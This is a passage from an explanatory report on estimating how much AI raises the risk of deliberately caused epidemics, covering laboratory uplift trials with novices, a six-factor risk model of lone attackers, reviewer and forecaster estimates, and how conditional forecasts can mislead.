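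AI also helps people with more training write better plans. In a 2026 trial by Anthropic with 33 participants, biologists with doctoral-level training who used AI scored 0.64 out of 1 for their written plans, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet. Even the best plan was not fully workable. There seems to be no published laboratory trial with experts. In a post for METR, Righetti calls such trials essential and wants researchers to start piloting them. They would be harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and success at original research is difficult to define.

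The gap between the two kinds of trial is unsurprising. In computer-based tasks, an AI can often produce the answer itself, and the person only has to ask for it and copy it out. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the models did better alone than novices did with the models' help, so the novices weren't getting everything the models could provide. At the lab bench, the person has to do the work by hand and can make clumsy mistakes even when the AI's advice is perfect.

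There is also much less laboratory evidence. Before their own trial, Hong and colleagues knew only of short studies and of pilots with at most ten participants. One pilot gave OpenAI's o1 model to some of its ten participants, who were Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience. The results slightly favoured AI, but ten people provide very weak evidence.

As of early December 2026, no laboratory trial with that year's models appeared to have been published, though a developer may have described one in a system card, the long document that accompanies a new model. Recent tests mostly examine what the AI can do by itself. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow OpenAI's latest model could carry out on its own.

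Another such test suggests that the newest models still have weaknesses that matter in laboratory work. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI systems the records of 20 real research decisions and asked what the laboratory should do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. A one-sentence hint often showed that they had the necessary knowledge, but a novice is unlikely to know which hint to give. However, these decisions came from drug discovery and genomics, where the right answer wasn't known in advance, and following an established procedure should require less of such judgement.

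### What a null result can rule out

Hong and colleagues didn't detect a difference between the groups in their main result. How much this tells us depends first on the trial's chance of detecting a real difference. They planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At those rates, 75 people in each group would have given a 90% chance of a significant result. Experts also expected more people to succeed than actually did.

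Having so few successes made the trial much less sensitive. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. If AI had tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%, the chance would have been 73%. By the standard formula, a trial with a 90% chance of detecting the doubling would need roughly 440 people in each group, nearly six times as many as took part. A trial can also fail to show uplift because the task is so easy that almost everyone in both groups succeeds.

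Even so, the result rules out some large effects. In Righetti's AI scenario, a trial finds that AI enables an extra 10% of science graduates to do the work. The upper end of Hong and colleagues' interval is 6.9 percentage points, so mid-2025 models probably had a smaller effect than that, at least for these participants over eight weeks. The trial in Righetti's scenario lasts three months, and the extra month might have made a difference.

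It is less clear how to use the trial's result in the risk equation. Righetti's baseline success rate for science graduates is 1%, well below the internet group's 6.6%. Multiplying that 1% by the highest ratio in the interval, 2.62, gives 2.6%. Adding the highest difference, 6.9 percentage points, gives 7.9%. Both are below the 11% in Righetti's AI scenario. Because the rest of the equation multiplies the success rate, the second method implies about three times as much risk from science graduates as the first. The trial can't show which method is right, since that depends on whether AI mostly helps people who were already close to succeeding or also helps those who would otherwise have had no chance.

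A null result also goes out of date as models improve. Participants had access to GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks of the trial, and to Claude Opus 4.1 only for the last few days. The results appeared in February 2026, six months after the trial ended. Being out of date matters more for a null result than for a positive one. If novices had gained a lot from the models of 2025, we could be fairly sure that better models would help them at least as much, but a lack of detectable help from those models is weak evidence about their successors.

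In a post for METR, Righetti therefore proposes running a new trial about every six months to check what test scores mean for real work. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year to prepare and run. Most of that cost is fixed, so adding another AI model to a trial is fairly cheap. Righetti thinks the main obstacle is finding people who can organise such studies. He accepts that his proposal works only where developers can still tighten a model's safeguards after its release.

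A trial is also limited by its participants' skill with AI. It measures what they get out of a model, which may be much less than the model could provide. People are getting more used to AI, and other companies build tools that make models easier to use, so the same model might give more uplift a year after its release. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case. An average novice is a reasonable stand-in for an average attacker, but someone who spends months learning to use AI well could gain more than the trial measured.

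The trial was also easier than a real attempt in some ways. Participants had a working laboratory and a stock of materials, nobody was trying to stop them, and the organisers paid them by the hour. They attended 37 of the 39 sessions on average, which is more persistence than Righetti expects from most attackers. Some of the tasks were simplified, and participants never had to combine them into one project. The trial was harder in other ways, because participants had 156 hours in all, couldn't study at home and couldn't ask another person for help.

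These differences would change the success rates of both groups, but their effect on the uplift is hard to predict. AI might be especially useful for the parts the trial left out, such as planning a whole project, in which case the trial would underestimate its effect. But if those parts depend mainly on money or contacts, AI would add less in reality than it did in the trial. Righetti, who helped run the trial, writes that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's effects in the real world.

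Trials need large samples partly because they count only success or failure, which a newer design avoids. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which everyone had eight hours to make the same piece of AI-training software run faster. The organisers randomly gave participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Every participant contributes a measured speed, so even those who do badly add information, and a trial can use fewer people. A developer could run a similar trial in biology to measure how much a new model adds to the previous one, but would need a third group with only the internet to measure how much AI adds in total.

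## Putting the factors together: a published estimate for lone attackers

An uplift trial can inform only one of the factors that determine the risk from lone attackers. To get from there to a number of deaths, Righetti multiplies six factors:

expected deaths a year = people who could afford to try × laboratory success rate × operational success rate × intent rate × chance of an epidemic × deaths per epidemic

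The first three factors give the number of people who could carry out an attack. Multiplying that by the intent rate gives the expected number of successful attacks per year, where success means releasing a working virus. This number is so low that it is practically the same as the probability of a successful attack. Righetti calculates the expected number separately for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with science degrees and everyone else, then adds up the results. He uses the same last two factors for all three groups.

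The chance of an epidemic is the probability that a released virus goes on to kill more than 10,000 people. Righetti's best guess is 20%, with a 90% credible interval from 10% to 40%. He multiplies rough guesses for three conditions: that some known virus could cause an epidemic today (40%), that the attacker would choose it (50%) and that the outbreak would then grow (80%). This gives 16%, which he rounds up. He publishes less evidence for this factor than for the others because the details are sensitive. The interval may well be too narrow. Respondents to the forecasting survey that informed his other inputs gave answers on the first condition that fell into two separate clusters, so he gave the survey little weight. A few respondents also seem to have misread the question, but if experts really are that divided, a range spanning a factor of four is hard to defend.

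For deaths per epidemic, he could use the long record of natural epidemics. He assumes about 2.5 million, with an interval from 100,000 to 10 million. This figure depends heavily on how much weight an analyst gives the largest epidemics. Most of the sources he compares imply an average between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths, but excluding epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers the average to between 400,000 and 1.1 million. A deliberate epidemic might kill fewer people than a natural one if attackers settle for whatever is easiest to make, but their intent to cause harm makes the mildest outcomes less likely.

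### The baseline

Righetti estimates that, without further progress in AI, 89,000 people could carry out an attack (23,000 to 405,000). He puts the probability of an epidemic at 0.15% a year (0.02% to 1.4%), or about one every 670 years, and expected deaths at about 2,000 a year (146 to 35,000). He considers this risk much smaller than other public health priorities.

People with doctorates make up a fifth of those who could attack, but by Righetti's best guesses they account for about three-quarters of the risk. He assumes their intent rate is ten times that of science graduates and 30 times that of everyone else. The baseline therefore depends mostly on how often a small number of trained biologists would try to cause an epidemic. Righetti names this as one of the two main sources of uncertainty in his results, along with how many people the worst epidemics would kill.

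The published figures don't quite match when multiplied. A 0.15% chance of an epidemic that kills 2.5 million people comes to 3,750 expected deaths a year, not the published 2,000. They differ because the published totals are medians from 100,000 runs of a Monte Carlo simulation, the technique that Murray and colleagues use for cyberattacks.

The 2.5 million deaths, by contrast, seems to be an average, which a few enormous epidemics can pull up. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoint between 100,000 and 10 million is 1 million. Multiplying 0.15% by 1 million gives 1,500 expected deaths, which is closer to the published total.

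Reporting the median also makes the risk look smaller than reporting the average would. Each simulation result already accounts for the fact that an epidemic probably won't happen in a given year. The median is the middle of the range of results produced by Righetti's uncertainty about the factors, so it gives no extra weight to the possibility that the risk is far higher than he thinks. If the results follow a lognormal distribution, a common choice for estimates that could be several times too high or too low, an interval from 146 to 35,000 implies an average of about 9,000 expected deaths a year, more than four times the published figure.

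### The main AI scenario

In Righetti's main scenario, a future AI system passes two tests. The first is the three-month laboratory trial, with 100 science graduates, in which AI raises the success rate by 10 percentage points over a comparison group that has the internet and AI about as good as the best models of 2023. In the second test, AI helps graduates write a plan for an attack within two weeks. A panel of judges chosen by the US national security community gives these plans an average score of 7 out of 9, compared with 3.5 for the internet-only teams in RAND's planning study. The scenario assumes that nobody takes further precautions.

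Only two of the six factors change. The laboratory success rates rise to 40% for people with doctorates, 11% for science graduates and 1% for everyone else, and the intent rate doubles for the two groups without doctorates.

The operational success rate stays the same, even though AI now helps with planning. Righetti reasons that people who can do the laboratory work without AI are unusually able, so they are also better than average at overcoming practical obstacles. If AI enables many more people to do the laboratory work, those who succeed at it will typically be less able and more likely to fail at a later stage. He assumes that AI's help with planning roughly offsets this, but he offers no calculation, and either effect could easily be larger.

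The table multiplies his best guesses for each group, so its totals differ slightly from the simulated ones.

| Group | People who could attack, baseline | People who could attack, with AI | Yearly chance of a successful attack, baseline | Yearly chance of a successful attack, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biology doctorates | 19,500 | 39,000 | 0.59% | 1.17% |
| Science degrees | 52,000 | 572,000 | 0.16% | 3.43% |
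| Everyone else | 26,000 | 520,000 | 0.03% | 1.04% |
| Total | 97,500 | 1,131,000 | 0.78% | 5.64% |

Righetti's simulation gives 981,000 capable people (206,000 to 4.87 million), about eleven times the baseline. The probability of an epidemic rises sevenfold, to 1.05% a year (0.15% to 12.75%), or about one epidemic every 95 years. Expected deaths also rise sevenfold, to 14,000 a year (1,200 to 305,000).

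The risk rises less than the number of capable people because 98% of the newly capable belong to the two groups with lower intent rates. AI multiplies the risk from science graduates by 22, since 11 times as many can do the work and each is twice as likely to try. It multiplies the risk from everyone else by 40. But these groups accounted for only about a quarter of the baseline risk, and AI merely doubles the risk from people with doctorates, who accounted for the rest. Weighting each increase by the group's share of the baseline gives the overall ratio:

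0.75 × 2 + 0.20 × 22 + 0.03 × 40 ≈ 7

So by these best guesses, the average capable person is less likely to attempt an attack with the new AI (about one in 20 million in a given year) than without it (about one in 12.5 million), even though Righetti doubles the intent rate for most of the capable people in the AI scenario.

That doubling accounts for nearly half of the increase in risk in the table, yet no trial measures it. A developer could measure the uplift in the laboratory perfectly and still be unsure of that part of the increase.

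In a more severe scenario, Righetti estimates a 1.3% chance of an epidemic each year and 52,000 expected deaths. These estimates cover only lone attackers, so he suggests treating them as a lower limit on the biological risk from AI with such capabilities, which states and larger groups could also use.

### Raising one factor, then two

Righetti also varied individual factors to see how much each affects expected deaths, and the results illustrate how a limiting factor works. The median stays below 10,000 expected deaths a year if only the science graduates' laboratory success rate rises, from 1% to 10%, and below 33,000 if only their intent rate rises, from 0.03 to 1 per million. If both rise, the median exceeds 100,000.

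The formula for when AI helps one group of attackers, 1 + s × (k − 1), gives results that fit all three. Science graduates account for about 20% of the baseline risk, so s is 0.2, and k is the factor by which AI multiplies their risk.

| Change for science graduates | Their risk multiplies by (k) | Total risk multiplies by | Expected deaths a year by the formula | Righetti's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
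| Laboratory success rises to 10% | 10 | 2.8 | 5,600 | Under 10,000 |
| Intent rises to one per million | 33 | 7.5 | 15,000 | Under 33,000 |
| Both | 333 | 67 | 135,000 | Over 100,000 |

By Righetti's figures, one change alone would add at most 8,000 expected deaths a year and the other at most 31,000, which sum to 39,000. Both changes happening together would add at least 98,000. The difference comes from people who become dangerous only if both changes happen, because with just one they would still lack either the ability or the wish to attack.

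Scarce intent therefore limits how much total risk rises when AI improves only people's skills. If ten times as many graduates could do the laboratory work, total risk would rise about threefold, because so few of them would try and because most of the baseline risk comes from other people. But better skills also make any later rise in intent more harmful. At today's laboratory success rate, raising graduates' intent to one per million adds at most 31,000 expected deaths a year. Once 10% of them can do the work, the same rise in intent adds at least 90,000. Relying on the scarcity of attackers to keep the risk low means assuming that they will still be scarce after AI makes attacks easier, and there are reasons to expect a better chance of success to attract more of them.

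But the combined result isn't a forecast, because an intent rate of one per million would mean 20 serious attempts a year by science graduates alone, far more than the public record suggests. That rate is 33 times Righetti's best guess and about three times the top of his interval. In the main AI scenario, graduates' laboratory success rate rises to 11% but their intent rate rises to only 0.06 per million, which is largely why expected deaths are 14,000 rather than 100,000.

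*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), which examines how wars between smaller powers could affect catastrophic terrorism, also concludes that increases in the number of attempts, their success rate and their severity compound one another. Its percentages express confidence that each factor will rise, and it does not estimate the size of the increases. The cyber models of Murray and colleagues spread AI's effect over all four factors, whereas Righetti's AI scenario concentrates it in laboratory success and intent, so an error in either has a large effect on his result.

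### Eleven reviewers

In March and April 2025, Righetti had 11 people review the model and make their own estimates. Six were subject experts, whom he chose partly for their differing views. They included Gary Ackerman, whose research on lone attackers informed the report, and Kathleen Vogel, a professor who has written about whether biological threats are exaggerated. The other five were superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events. The Forecasting Research Institute recommended them, and Righetti didn't know their views beforehand.

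The reviewers gave a range for every factor and then saw the overall estimate that the model calculated from their answers. If they disagreed with it, they could enter a different one. Righetti then sent them a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and they could revise their own answers. The table compares the medians of their overall estimates with Righetti's estimates.

| Estimate | Righetti | Six experts | All 11 reviewers |
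|---|---|---|---|
| People who could attack | 89,000 → 981,000 | 75,000 → 350,000 | Not reported |
| Yearly probability of an epidemic | 0.15% → 1.05% | 0.2% → 0.6% | 0.1% → 0.6% |
| Expected deaths a year | 2,000 → 14,000 | 5,000 → 7,000 | 2,000 → 8,000 |

Righetti describes the expert reviewers' medians as similar to his own, which is fair given how wide everyone's ranges are. But the reviewers expect AI to have a much smaller effect than he does. Their medians imply an increase of 0.4 percentage points a year, compared with his 0.9, and about 275,000 more capable people, compared with his 892,000.

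The experts' figures for deaths are harder to interpret. Their median probability triples, but their median for expected deaths rises by only 40%. This can happen because the two medians may come from different people, and with only six experts, one or two unusual answers can shift either one. So the medians are weak evidence that AI would add only 2,000 expected deaths a year.

The reviewers' comments suggest some reasons for the smaller increase. At least one left the intent rate unchanged because raising it seemed too speculative. Both groups of reviewers thought the chance of an epidemic would depend on who carried out the attack, whereas Righetti uses 20% for everyone. One expected molecular biologists with doctorates to be able to cause 100 to 1,000 times more harm than science graduates. If the people AI makes capable are much less likely to start an epidemic, or would start smaller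 ones, Righetti's model overstates the increase.

Another reviewer argued that the cost of equipment and supplies limits how far AI can raise the risk. In Righetti's model, cost has little effect on this, because he assumes that 60% of the American graduates he counts could already afford an attempt. To support the objection, the reviewer would need evidence that an attempt costs much more than Righetti thinks, or that people can spend much less of their wealth on one. A third reviewer didn't expect AI to solve the technical problems for a lone attacker at all. That may be right, but the estimate is for a scenario in which a trial has shown that it can, so this doubt isn't a reason to lower the estimate.

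The reviewers' disagreement about intent could instead raise the estimated increase in risk. Four reviewers argued that people with technical degrees are less likely than others to turn to terrorism, while two argued the opposite. One reviewer rejected the assumption that people with doctorates have an intent rate 30 times higher than people without a science degree. If all three groups had the same intent rate in the baseline, most of the risk would no longer come from people with doctorates. In the AI scenario, the risk would then grow by at least the same factor as the number of capable people, which is about eleven, instead of by a factor of seven.

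It is hard to know how much weight to give the reviewers' agreement, because they had read Righetti's draft, including his estimates and reasoning, and people tend to stay close to a number they have just seen. He acknowledges this and compares his totals with the forecasting survey, whose respondents hadn't seen his estimates. The respondents' median probability rose from about 0.3% to about 2% a year in the closest comparable scenario, also a sevenfold increase.

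The two estimates cover slightly different events. The survey includes epidemics caused by laboratory accidents, which Righetti thinks may explain its higher figures. But it counts only epidemics with more than 100,000 deaths, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. That is ten times Righetti's threshold, which should make the survey's figures lower. The estimates also aren't fully independent, because Righetti helped run the survey (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) and used some of its answers to set the factors in his model.

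### Why the range widens

The range of estimates widens at each stage of the calculation. Righetti notes that the reviewers' typical range covers about one order of magnitude for the number of capable people, two for the probability of an epidemic and three for expected deaths. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so in the last case the high estimate is about a thousand times the low one. His own ranges widen less than the experts' do, as the baseline figures show:

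| Baseline estimate | Righetti's 90% interval | High end ÷ low end | Experts' median interval | High end ÷ low end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who could attack | 23,000 to 405,000 | 18 | 20,000 to 238,000 | 12 |
| Yearly probability of an epidemic | 0.02% to 1.4% | 70 | 0.01% to 1% | 100 |
| Expected deaths a year | 146 to 35,000 | 240 | 58 to 237,000 | 4,100 |

Each stage multiplies the previous result by another quantity that nobody knows well. The number of capable people is estimated partly from records of degrees and wealth. The probability of an epidemic also depends on whether an outbreak would grow and on the intent rate, for which Righetti's range spans a factor of 100 in the two groups with degrees. Expected deaths depend on the size of the epidemic as well, and the range for that also spans a factor of 100.

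The ranges don't simply multiply, because several independent factors seldom all turn out to be very high or very low at once. If each factor follows a lognormal curve, and w is the width of its range in orders of magnitude, the widths combine like this:

width of the product = √(w₁² + w₂² + …)

If two factors each have a range of two orders of magnitude, their product has a range of about 2.8 orders of magnitude. The high end is about 670 times the low end, rather than 10,000 times.

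Under this rule, the factors with the widest ranges account for most of the width of the total range. If the range for expected deaths spans three orders of magnitude and the range for the number of capable people spans one, learning that number exactly would narrow the total only to √(3² − 1²), or about 2.8 orders of magnitude. Better counts of graduates or a more accurate laboratory success rate would therefore do little to narrow the estimate of expected deaths. Research on intent could help more, though Righetti expects it to be difficult.

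The reviewers' median intervals also understate their disagreement. Righetti takes the median of their low estimates and the median of their high ones, which removes the most extreme answers at both ends. For several factors, some reviewers' ranges didn't overlap. Each reviewer was supposed to be 90% sure that their range contained the true value, so at least one must have been wrong, and perhaps badly overconfident.

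An uplift trial is more useful for estimating the difference AI makes, because it measures the factor that changes most in the AI scenario. But that difference also depends on the intent rate and the chance that an outbreak grows. Righetti estimates that the yearly probability of an epidemic increases by about 1 percentage point in this scenario, but thinks the increase could be anywhere from 0.1 to 10 points.

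## What experts forecast with and without AI

Righetti builds his estimate from six factors, but a researcher can also ask people to estimate the total directly. In conditional forecasting, a forecaster first estimates how likely an epidemic is in a given year, then estimates it again assuming AI has reached a stated capability. The difference between the two answers is that person's estimate of the added risk. Because the same person gives both answers, many errors cancel when one is divided by the other.

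The largest study of this kind is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, published in July 2025. The institute asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters for the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. It then asked for the same probability under 13 hypothetical AI results from the first three months of 2026, such as a high score on a biology test or a large number of non-experts able to make a virus with AI's help.

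Most of the experts had a doctorate, and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. The institute found some of them at leading molecular biology laboratories and others at think tanks and workshops on AI and biosecurity. People who attend these workshops may worry more about the subject than the average biologist does.

### From 0.3% to 1.5%

The median expert put the risk of an epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people at 0.3% a year, without assuming anything about AI. The forecast rose to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory troubleshooting. That fivefold increase, or 1.2 percentage points, adds at least 1,200 expected deaths a year. Some of the other AI capabilities raised the forecast by a similar amount.

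The Forecasting Research Institute describes the superforecasters' results as similar to the experts'. But according to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, superforecasters in the institute's 2022 tournament on threats to humanity generally gave lower probabilities of catastrophe from pathogens than experts did. Many of those experts studied catastrophic risks for a living, so they may have been unusually pessimistic.

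The 0.3% isn't quite a baseline in the sense of a world without the capability. It is a forecast for 2028 as the experts expected it to be, which includes some chance that AI would gain the capability anyway. For any one forecaster, the answers should satisfy

overall risk = P(capability) × risk with it + P(no capability) × risk without it

If someone put the risk at 0.3% overall and 1.5% with the capability, and thought the capability had a 10% chance of arriving in time, their risk without it would be about 0.17%. The capability would then increase the risk ninefold, not fivefold as comparing 1.5% with 0.3% suggests. They couldn't consistently give the capability more than a 20% chance of arriving in time, because it would then account for more than 0.3% risk by itself.

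A different problem may make the increase look too large. Most respondents expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. If they suppose that it does so by early 2026, they also have to suppose that AI is progressing much faster than they thought and will have two more years to improve before the forecast period starts. Some of the 1.2 points may therefore come from other things AI could do by 2028, rather than from the skill that the test measures.

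When asked to suppose that AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a known virus, the median expert forecast 1.25%, slightly lower than the median forecast for a high score on a test. This is odd, because the practical ability should be far more alarming than the score. Perhaps respondents took the score as a sign of rapid progress in general. With only 46 experts and very different answers, the medians could also have come out in this order by chance.

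### With safeguards and screening

The institute also asked experts to repeat the forecast assuming protective measures were in place. Developers of the leading models would have to keep the weights private and install safeguards against jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into answering requests it should refuse. Major economies would also require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. With these measures, the median expert's forecast fell from 1.25% to 0.4%. The measures also brought the forecast back close to 0.3% when respondents assumed that AI had enabled 10% of non-experts instead of half.

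By these figures, the measures would remove about 90% of the increase, or 0.85 of 0.95 percentage points. Screening also hinders attackers who don't use AI, so with screening and no new AI capability, the risk would presumably be below 0.3%. AI's contribution in a world with these measures should be measured from that lower figure, which would make it more than 0.1 percentage points.

The forecast also depends on every measure being in force, so it doesn't apply if people can download equally capable models.

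### A capability that arrived early

The supposition about the virology test came true before the study appeared. The Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 already matched the top team in April 2025, which the median respondent had not expected until after 2030. AI had probably also reached another of the 13 capabilities in the survey, giving strong answers to long written questions about biological risks. Most experts had expected the capabilities to arrive between 2030 and 2040. By late 2025, NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan*, based on interviews with 21 experts, reported that language models were performing at expert level in biological domains.

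The condition now holds, so the study, taken literally, implies a risk of 1.5% a year. But the institute surveyed a new group of 77 forecasters for a follow-up that it began planning in August 2025, and their median forecast for 2028 was again 0.3%. It was no higher even though the follow-up defined the event slightly more broadly, also counting an outbreak that did $1 trillion of damage, however few people it killed.

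These were different people, and some may not have heard about o3's result. Still, if the conditional forecasts predicted well how experts react when a capability arrives, the new figure should have been closer to 1.5%. Once AI had passed the test, forecasters may have decided that passing it mattered less than they had thought. That can be reasonable, since a high score doesn't necessarily mean much practical help, but it can also be a way to avoid an uncomfortable conclusion. We can't tell which happened from the two medians.

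### Who predicted the laboratory trial

The follow-up was about the trial by Hong and colleagues, in which AI gave novices no detectable advantage on the main measure. Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts what share of the novices in each trial group would complete all three core tasks.

| | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
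|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virology experts' median | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. Superforecasters came closest to the actual success rates, and the virologists, who know the work best, were furthest away. Perhaps they find it hard to remember how difficult the work was when they began.

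However, it is less clear which group forecast the size of AI's effect most accurately. The virologists' medians imply that AI would raise the success rate by about a third, while the superforecasters' imply that AI would double it. AI made no detectable difference, so the virologists' ratio was closer to the result. The groups were also small, and none of the differences between them was statistically significant. When the institute repeatedly resampled the answers, superforecasters had the lowest forecasts and virologists the highest in more than 75% of the samples.

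Forecasters underestimated how soon AI would do well on a written test, then overestimated how much it would help beginners in a laboratory. Raising or lowering every forecast about AI would not correct both errors.

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters learned the result and answered again. Twenty-six lowered their forecast of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Their forecasts of the chance that novices could make a virus from start to finish fell considerably more.

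A small change is what we would expect from people who never thought that mid-2025 models had added much to the risk.

### Why fivefold uplift only doubles the risk

The institute also asked forecasters what they would predict if someone repeated the trial in 2026 with newer models and found a large effect. If 25% of people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 5% of people with only the internet, the median forecast of an outbreak would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. A fivefold uplift would therefore slightly more than double the forecast risk. If half of the participants succeeded, the forecast would be 1.3%, close to the 1.25% that the 2025 experts predicted if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a virus.

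A scarcity of willing attackers can't by itself explain why forecasters expect the total risk only to double. It keeps the absolute increase small but doesn't change the ratio of risk with AI to risk without it. Either much of the risk has to come from other sources, or the newly capable people have to be less dangerous than those who were capable before.

If AI helps only one group of attackers, it multiplies the total risk by 1 + s × (k − 1), where s is that group's share of the original risk and k is the factor by which that share rises. This formula fits the forecasts well if s is one third and k is the factor by which the novices' success rate rises.

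| Success rate with AI in the supposed trial | k | Risk by the formula, with s = 1/3 | Median forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 5 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 10 | 1.2% | 1.3% |

Forecasters answered as if novices' laboratory skill affected only about a third of the risk. This is plausible, because the question covered every human-caused outbreak, including accidental releases from laboratories. It also covered outbreaks caused by states and trained biologists, and a trial with novices doesn't measure how much AI would help those groups. In Righetti's model, which excludes accidents and states, people without doctorates account for about a quarter of the baseline risk.

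The formula is one possible explanation. Another is that forecasters think novices affect more than a third of the risk but expect those who need AI's help to be worse at the later stages of an attack, such as avoiding arrest. They don't seem to have doubted that the trial measured something relevant to the technical work, since most thought success in it was strongly correlated with the ability to make a more dangerous virus. The discount therefore comes mostly from the stages after the laboratory work, or from outbreaks that involve no novices.

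Few of the forecasters expected to see a fivefold uplift soon. After learning the 2025 result, they predicted that 7% of people with AI would succeed if researchers repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. The middle half of the forecasts for 2030 ranged only from 8% to 15%. But similar forecasters had recently expected AI progress on the virology test to take at least five years longer than it did, and SecureBio's later work on the trial suggests that newer models avoid some of the mistakes that held participants back, so a result well above 7% wouldn't be very surprising.

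### Very small numbers and very different answers

The medians don't show how widely forecasters disagreed. In the first round of the follow-up, a quarter of forecasters put the yearly risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter put it at 1% or more, so even the middle half of the answers spanned a 200-fold range.

Such numbers are hard to grasp intuitively. When Righetti sent his own model to reviewers, he included a list of more familiar probabilities to compare with their answers. The chance that a random American is a Harvard student is about 1 in 15,000, and the chance that a random person anywhere is a millionaire is about 1 in 140. The lower of the two forecasts above is slightly below the first probability, and the higher is slightly above the second. Few people could explain why the risk of an epidemic should be closer to one than to the other.

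Vague phrases, the usual alternative to numbers, are worse. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, points out in the Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting* that experts like phrases such as "a distinct possibility", which can mean anything from a 20% to an 80% chance. Two experts could both use that phrase for years without noticing that they disagreed. If one wrote 0.005% and the other 1%, they would see the disagreement and could at least start to find out why.

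The forecasters moved closer together, and their ranges narrowed considerably, when they repeated the survey after seeing the trial's results and one another's answers. The institute rightly takes this as a sign of growing consensus, but people tend to move towards a group's figure whether or not the group is right. Because the forecasters saw both at once, we can't tell how much of the agreement came from the trial's results.

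### No score for rare events

Election and weather forecasters soon learn how accurate they are, but a year without an epidemic gives little evidence about whether a forecast of 0.3% was better than one of 1.5%.

Even a forecast of a much more likely event can be hard to score. Righetti mentions a 2005 survey in which experts estimated a 50% chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years. Al-Qaeda in Iraq used chemicals in a series of attacks in 2007, so the event arguably happened, but probably not in the form many of those experts feared. One outcome also can't show whether 50% was a good estimate.

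As an indirect check, the institute scored the 77 forecasters on 12 questions about the trial and compared the best 15 with everyone else. Ten of the 15 were superforecasters, five were biosecurity experts, and none were virologists. Their median forecast of an outbreak was 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the whole group, and it fell to 0.10% after the results. But the middle half of their forecasts still ran from 0.01% to about 0.7%. The people who best predicted what novices would do in a laboratory disagreed about the risk almost as much as everyone else, which makes sense if the disagreement is mostly about intent, accidents and how outbreaks spread.

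*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Tetlock et al., 2022) proposes scoring people on how well they predict other forecasters' judgements when the outcome of the event can't be used to score them. This gives quick feedback and rewards people for understanding views they don't share. However, if the group is wrong, the method rewards whoever best predicts its error.

Better questions might help more. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to find questions whose answers would significantly change the interviewees' views about AI risk. They came up with 75 questions. Whether a repeated trial would find a large effect is a good question by that standard, because forecasters have already said how much such a result would change their forecasts. Researchers could also answer it within a year or so.

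### How the question affects the answer

The follow-up's results suggest that conditional forecasts should be read with caution. Before the trial's results came out, the median forecaster expected 27% of people with AI to succeed and gave an outbreak a 0.3% chance. Yet when the institute asked forecasters to suppose that a future trial found a 25% success rate, the median chance they gave an outbreak was 0.7%. If they already expected a success rate of about a quarter, supposing it should hardly have changed their answer.

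This pattern could arise without any bias in the forecasts. The hypothetical trial used newer models, and its internet-only group succeeded less often than forecasters had predicted, so AI's effect was larger. Medians can also show this pattern even if every individual is consistent. But asking people to imagine a particular result may itself raise their estimates, because it draws their attention to one route to disaster and suggests that the researcher expects a change. If so, conditional forecasts exaggerate AI's added risk, and asking the same person twice makes the exaggeration worse instead of cancelling it out.

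Experts' answers about individual steps in the 2025 survey appear inconsistent with their forecasts of the total risk. The typical answers for people with doctorates imply an 11% laboratory success rate and an intent rate of ten per million a year. Combined with Righetti's values for the other factors, these give about a 2% chance of an epidemic each year from that group alone, while the median expert forecast 0.3% for all human-caused epidemics. The comparison isn't exact, because the survey's threshold for an epidemic is ten times as many deaths as Righetti's, and respondents may have thought attackers less likely to succeed outside the laboratory than he does. Even so, the sevenfold gap suggests that some respondents would have given a different total if they had worked it out step by step.

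In instructions to reviewers, Righetti warns of the opposite error, in which people who multiply many separate probabilities get a total that is too low, partly because they hesitate to give any single stage a very high probability. Forecasting the total directly avoids this problem but hides the reasoning, so a critic can't find the step where two forecasters disagree.

The survey, Righetti's model and his five superforecaster reviewers all put the risk without new AI capabilities at between 0.1% and 0.3% a year. Their agreement is weaker confirmation than three independent estimates would be, since Righetti drew on the survey for several of his model's factors, and the institute recommended the reviewers for their high-quality answers in the survey.

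## How the comparison can mislead

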